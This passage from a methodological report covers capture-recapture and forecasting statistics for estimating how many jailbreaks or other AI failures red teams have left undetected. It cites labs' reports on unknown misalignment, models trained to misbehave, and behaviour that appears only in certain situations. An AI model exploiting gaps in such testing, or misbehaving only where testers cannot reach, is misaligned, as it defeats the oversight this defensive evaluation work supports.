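Failures that neither team could reach have the same effect on the total as dependence between the teams. Adding the 30 on the internal channel raises the number that A and B both missed from 18 to 48, giving an odds ratio of 48/18, or about 2.7. A lab that sets the upper limit at 3 is therefore assuming that there are at most 36 such failures, even if the teams are independent on everything else. To defend that limit, the lab has to explain why there aren't more, using what it knows about the system and what the teams could access.

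Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, turn this reasoning into a formal method that uses every pair of lists. Each pair gives its own range for the total, and the true total has to lie in all of them. For the lab, odds ratios from 1 to 3 give these ranges:

| Pair | Lowest total | Highest total |
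|---|---|---|
| A and B | 45 | 81 |
| A and C | 49.5 | 98.5 |
| B and C | 55 | 119 |

Only totals from 55 to 81 fall in all three ranges, which means 23 to 49 failures are still undetected. This is narrower than the range from A and B alone. The lower end could easily have been different, though, because it depends on the three failures that B and C share. If they had shared four, it would have been 49.5. Sun and colleagues therefore widen the range at both ends to allow for chance, either by simulating new data sets or by testing which totals fit the counts well enough.

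They used the method to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels. Their three samples came from fieldwork, treatment centres and a crisis shelter, and together included 306 people. If the samples were independent, the 95% interval for the total was 397 to 490. With odds ratios between 1 and 3, it was 425 to 617, and with ratios up to 10, it was 454 to 1,284. The assumption that ratios were at least 1 was based partly on how the fieldwork began, with people selected by treatment centres or needle exchanges. The data also supported it, since the fieldwork and shelter samples alone gave an estimated total of 272, fewer than the 306 people already seen.

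In simulations, these wider intervals reached their stated coverage when the limits on dependence were correct, but they can fall short if the true odds ratio is outside those limits. The common alternative is to fit several models and keep the one with the best fit score. Its 95% intervals contained the true total at most about 80% of the time.

Theodoro tried a simpler version in the live test of agent logs, where the true count was available. The intervals allowed the odds ratio between telemetry and the end state to be anything from 1 up to a limit:

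| Highest odds ratio allowed | True count inside interval (277 runs) | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 24 actions |
| 1.25 | 263 | 32 actions |
| 1.5 | 271 | 40 actions |
| 2 | 271 | 57 actions |

A limit of 1.25 was enough for 95% coverage, but Theodoro chose the limits after seeing the results. A telemetry log and a record of the end state are also very different sources, while human testers who have read the same published attacks are probably more alike, so a lab should not copy the 1.25 limit.

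The lab might try to estimate the odds ratio from its planted faults. Suppose A and B each caught 6 of the 12, with 4 in common. Then each caught 2 that the other missed, and neither caught the remaining 4, so the odds ratio is 4 × 4 / (2 × 2) = 4. With so few faults, the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 44, which is too wide to use. The lab would need about 144 planted faults to know the ratio to within a factor of two. It would also have to assume that the ratio is the same for real failures as for planted ones.

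### Forecasting what a fourth team will find

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes "how much could one discover?" from "how much will we discover?" The lab can check its answer to the second question by hiring a fourth team.

On average, each team found 21/3 = 7 failures that the other two had missed. A fourth team with similar skills and methods should therefore find about 7 new ones, or somewhat fewer because three teams, rather than two, have already searched.

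Good and Toulmin published the usual formula for such forecasts in 1956, improving on an earlier answer to a question from the naturalist Alexander Corbet. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) recounts that Corbet had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and asked how many new species another two years would bring. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. The formula alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on) and estimates 75 new species.

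To see where the alternating signs come from, suppose a failure turns up λ times on average in the effort so far, and the lab plans t times as much effort again. The chance that the failure is absent from the first search but present in the second is

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λt)) = e^(−λ) × (λt − (λt)²/2 + (λt)³/6 − …).

The chance of seeing it exactly once in the first search is e^(−λ) × λ, the chance of seeing it exactly twice is e^(−λ) × λ²/2, and so on. Added up over all failures, these chances are the expected values of f1, f2 and the later counts. The forecast is therefore

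new failures = f1 × t − f2 × t² + f3 × t³ − …

The lab has f1 = 21, f2 = 10 and f3 = 1. One more team would add a third of the past effort, so t is 1/3 and the forecast is 7 − 1.1 + 0.04, or 5.9. Three more teams would double the effort, so t is 1 and the forecast is 21 − 10 + 1, or 12.

The formula is reliable only up to about a doubling of the number of teams, because beyond that the powers of t grow quickly and magnify chance errors in the counts. For six more teams it gives 42 − 40 + 8 = 10 new failures, which is impossible because it is fewer than the formula gives for three more.

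Böhme gives another formula, borrowed from ecology, that doesn't break down in this way. It starts from an estimate u of the failures left, such as Chao's 14.7. With k teams so far, the number of new failures that m more teams will find is

u × [1 − (1 − f1/(k × u + f1))^m].

| More teams | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and Toulmin | 5.9 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Böhme's formula with Chao's estimate | 4.7 | 10.1 | 13.3 | 14.3 |

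These forecasts level off at 14.7. Because Chao's estimate is a lower bound, the forecasts for many more teams will probably be too low.

The lab can compare the two formulas before hiring anyone. It leaves out one team, forecasts that team's new finds from the other two, and looks at what the team actually found:

| Team left out | Good and Toulmin | Böhme's formula | New failures it found |
|---|---|---|---|
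| A | 9.3 | 7.7 | 9 |
| B | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7 |
| C | 9.0 | 6.7 | 5 |

Good and Toulmin's formula was too high every time because it assumes many small samples, in which a failure can turn up any number of times. Here, each team lists a failure at most once and finds a large share of the failures. Böhme's formula was right on average, which makes 5 a better forecast than 6 or 7 for the fourth team. The three checks share data, so they are weaker evidence than three independent checks would be.

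Statisticians have found ways to forecast further ahead, but less accurately. Orlitsky and colleagues smooth the formula by giving less weight to its later terms. They prove that this extends the range to a multiple of past effort that grows with the logarithm of the sample size, and that no method can extend it much further in the worst case. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) identifies an "elbow" at one doubling, beyond which forecasts improve more slowly as data accumulate. Based on the rates Eriksson gives, halving the worst-case error takes about four times as much data for a forecast of one doubling, and about sixteen times as much if the new effort is three times the old.

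Eriksson also tested how often 95% prediction intervals contained the true value. On American surnames, a smoothed formula's intervals contained it 48% of the time when the new sample was twice as large as the old, and never when it was five times as large. Eriksson's new method reached 95% in both cases, but its coverage fell to 78% with 5,000 equally common species and a new sample five times as large.

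For one doubling or less, Eriksson provides a simple prediction interval. Its variance is the forecast plus f1 × t² + f2 × t⁴ + f3 × t⁶ and so on. For the fourth team the variance is 8.4, so the standard error is 2.9 and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 12. The interval assumes finds arrive one at a time and independently. A team's finds come as a group, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Eriksson says good intervals for grouped finds are still an open problem.

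If the fourth team finds 5 new failures, the forecast was right. But it would have been equally right with 30 or 3,000 failures on the internal channel, because a similar team can't reach those either. A correct forecast helps the lab decide whether to pay for another team of the same kind, but it doesn't confirm the estimated total.

A forecast that misses badly can be more informative than an accurate one. If the fourth team finds 25 new failures in the same frozen version, it is probably reaching failures that the first three could not. The lab should then stop using the old estimate and look at what the new team did differently.

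### How many forecasts a lab needs

One correct forecast is little evidence that a lab's intervals are calibrated. Suppose its 90% intervals contain the true number in exactly 90% of cases so far. The real coverage could still be quite different:

| Forecasts | Correct | 95% range for the real coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |

A method with a real coverage of only 80% would still get at least 18 of 20 intervals right about one time in five. Small samples can also mislead in the other direction. In Theodoro's pilot, 18 of 20 intervals on recorded sessions contained the true count. Partly because of this result, the full study was predicted to fail, but it passed.

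About 100 independent forecasts seems a reasonable minimum for calling 90% intervals roughly calibrated. If the same few teams take part in every forecast, or every forecast concerns the same model, 100 forecasts may provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones. The lab has to write down each forecast before the new team starts, and it should report how wide the intervals were.

At four forecasts a year, a lab would take 25 years to collect 100. It could go faster by making separate forecasts for many parts of its system, such as individual filters, access rules and logs, and using different AI models as finders. Those forecasts would show how well the method works for AI finders on such parts. The lab would still need forecasts for human attackers.

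### What labs report and what rules ask for

Anthropic's 2026 risk reports address failures that nobody has found. In the August report, Anthropic argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models covered. It draws on experience with earlier models, on models it deliberately trained to misbehave, and on how it trained and tested the current ones. It rates the separate lines of evidence in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely". It also lists a limitation, which is that some misalignment may appear only in certain situations and be harder to find than it expects.

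Phrases like these are hard to check. If "very unlikely" meant 5%, it would be consistent with one bad model in twenty, and a lab releases too few models to tell 5% from 15%. A forecast of how often a model will misbehave is easier to check, because the lab can compare it with the model's behaviour after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This resembles the fourth-team forecast, although a rate of misbehaviour is not the same as a number of undetected failures.

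Labs' standards don't always specify what form the evidence should take. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic makes a recommendation for models that could significantly help people make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Developers should make "a strong argument" that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and even well-resourced attackers should be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak models". A lab could use an estimate of undetected jailbreaks in such an argument, but how long an attacker needs to find one is probably more relevant, since a single reliable jailbreak may be enough.

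Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimates can be qualitative or numerical, so a company can comply without estimating how many failures remain.

### What an estimate should state

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends that reports on vulnerabilities found by AI include, among other things, the number of findings before and after deduplication, the number that maintainers accepted, their severity, and the number and cost of runs, including failed ones. A lab that publishes an estimate of undetected failures should also report how many finders found each failure. With the seven counts in the first table, an outsider could recalculate every estimate there except the one from planted faults.

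A lab should define its counting rule with particular care. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, so two labs could give the same number and mean very different things. With its estimate, a lab should also report who the finders were, which version they searched, what they had access to, when they searched and what range of dependence it considers plausible.

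For the invented lab, a complete statement might read:

> In March, three teams of outside testers searched the 1 March version of our model and filters through the public interface. They found 32 failures, counting those with the same fix as one. If one team finding a failure at most triples the odds that another team finds it, between 1 and 170 failures remain undetected. This range includes up to about 36 failures that none of the teams could have reached, but we did not search our internal channels and can't rule out more. We expect a fourth team of the same kind to find about 5 new failures, and we will publish the result.
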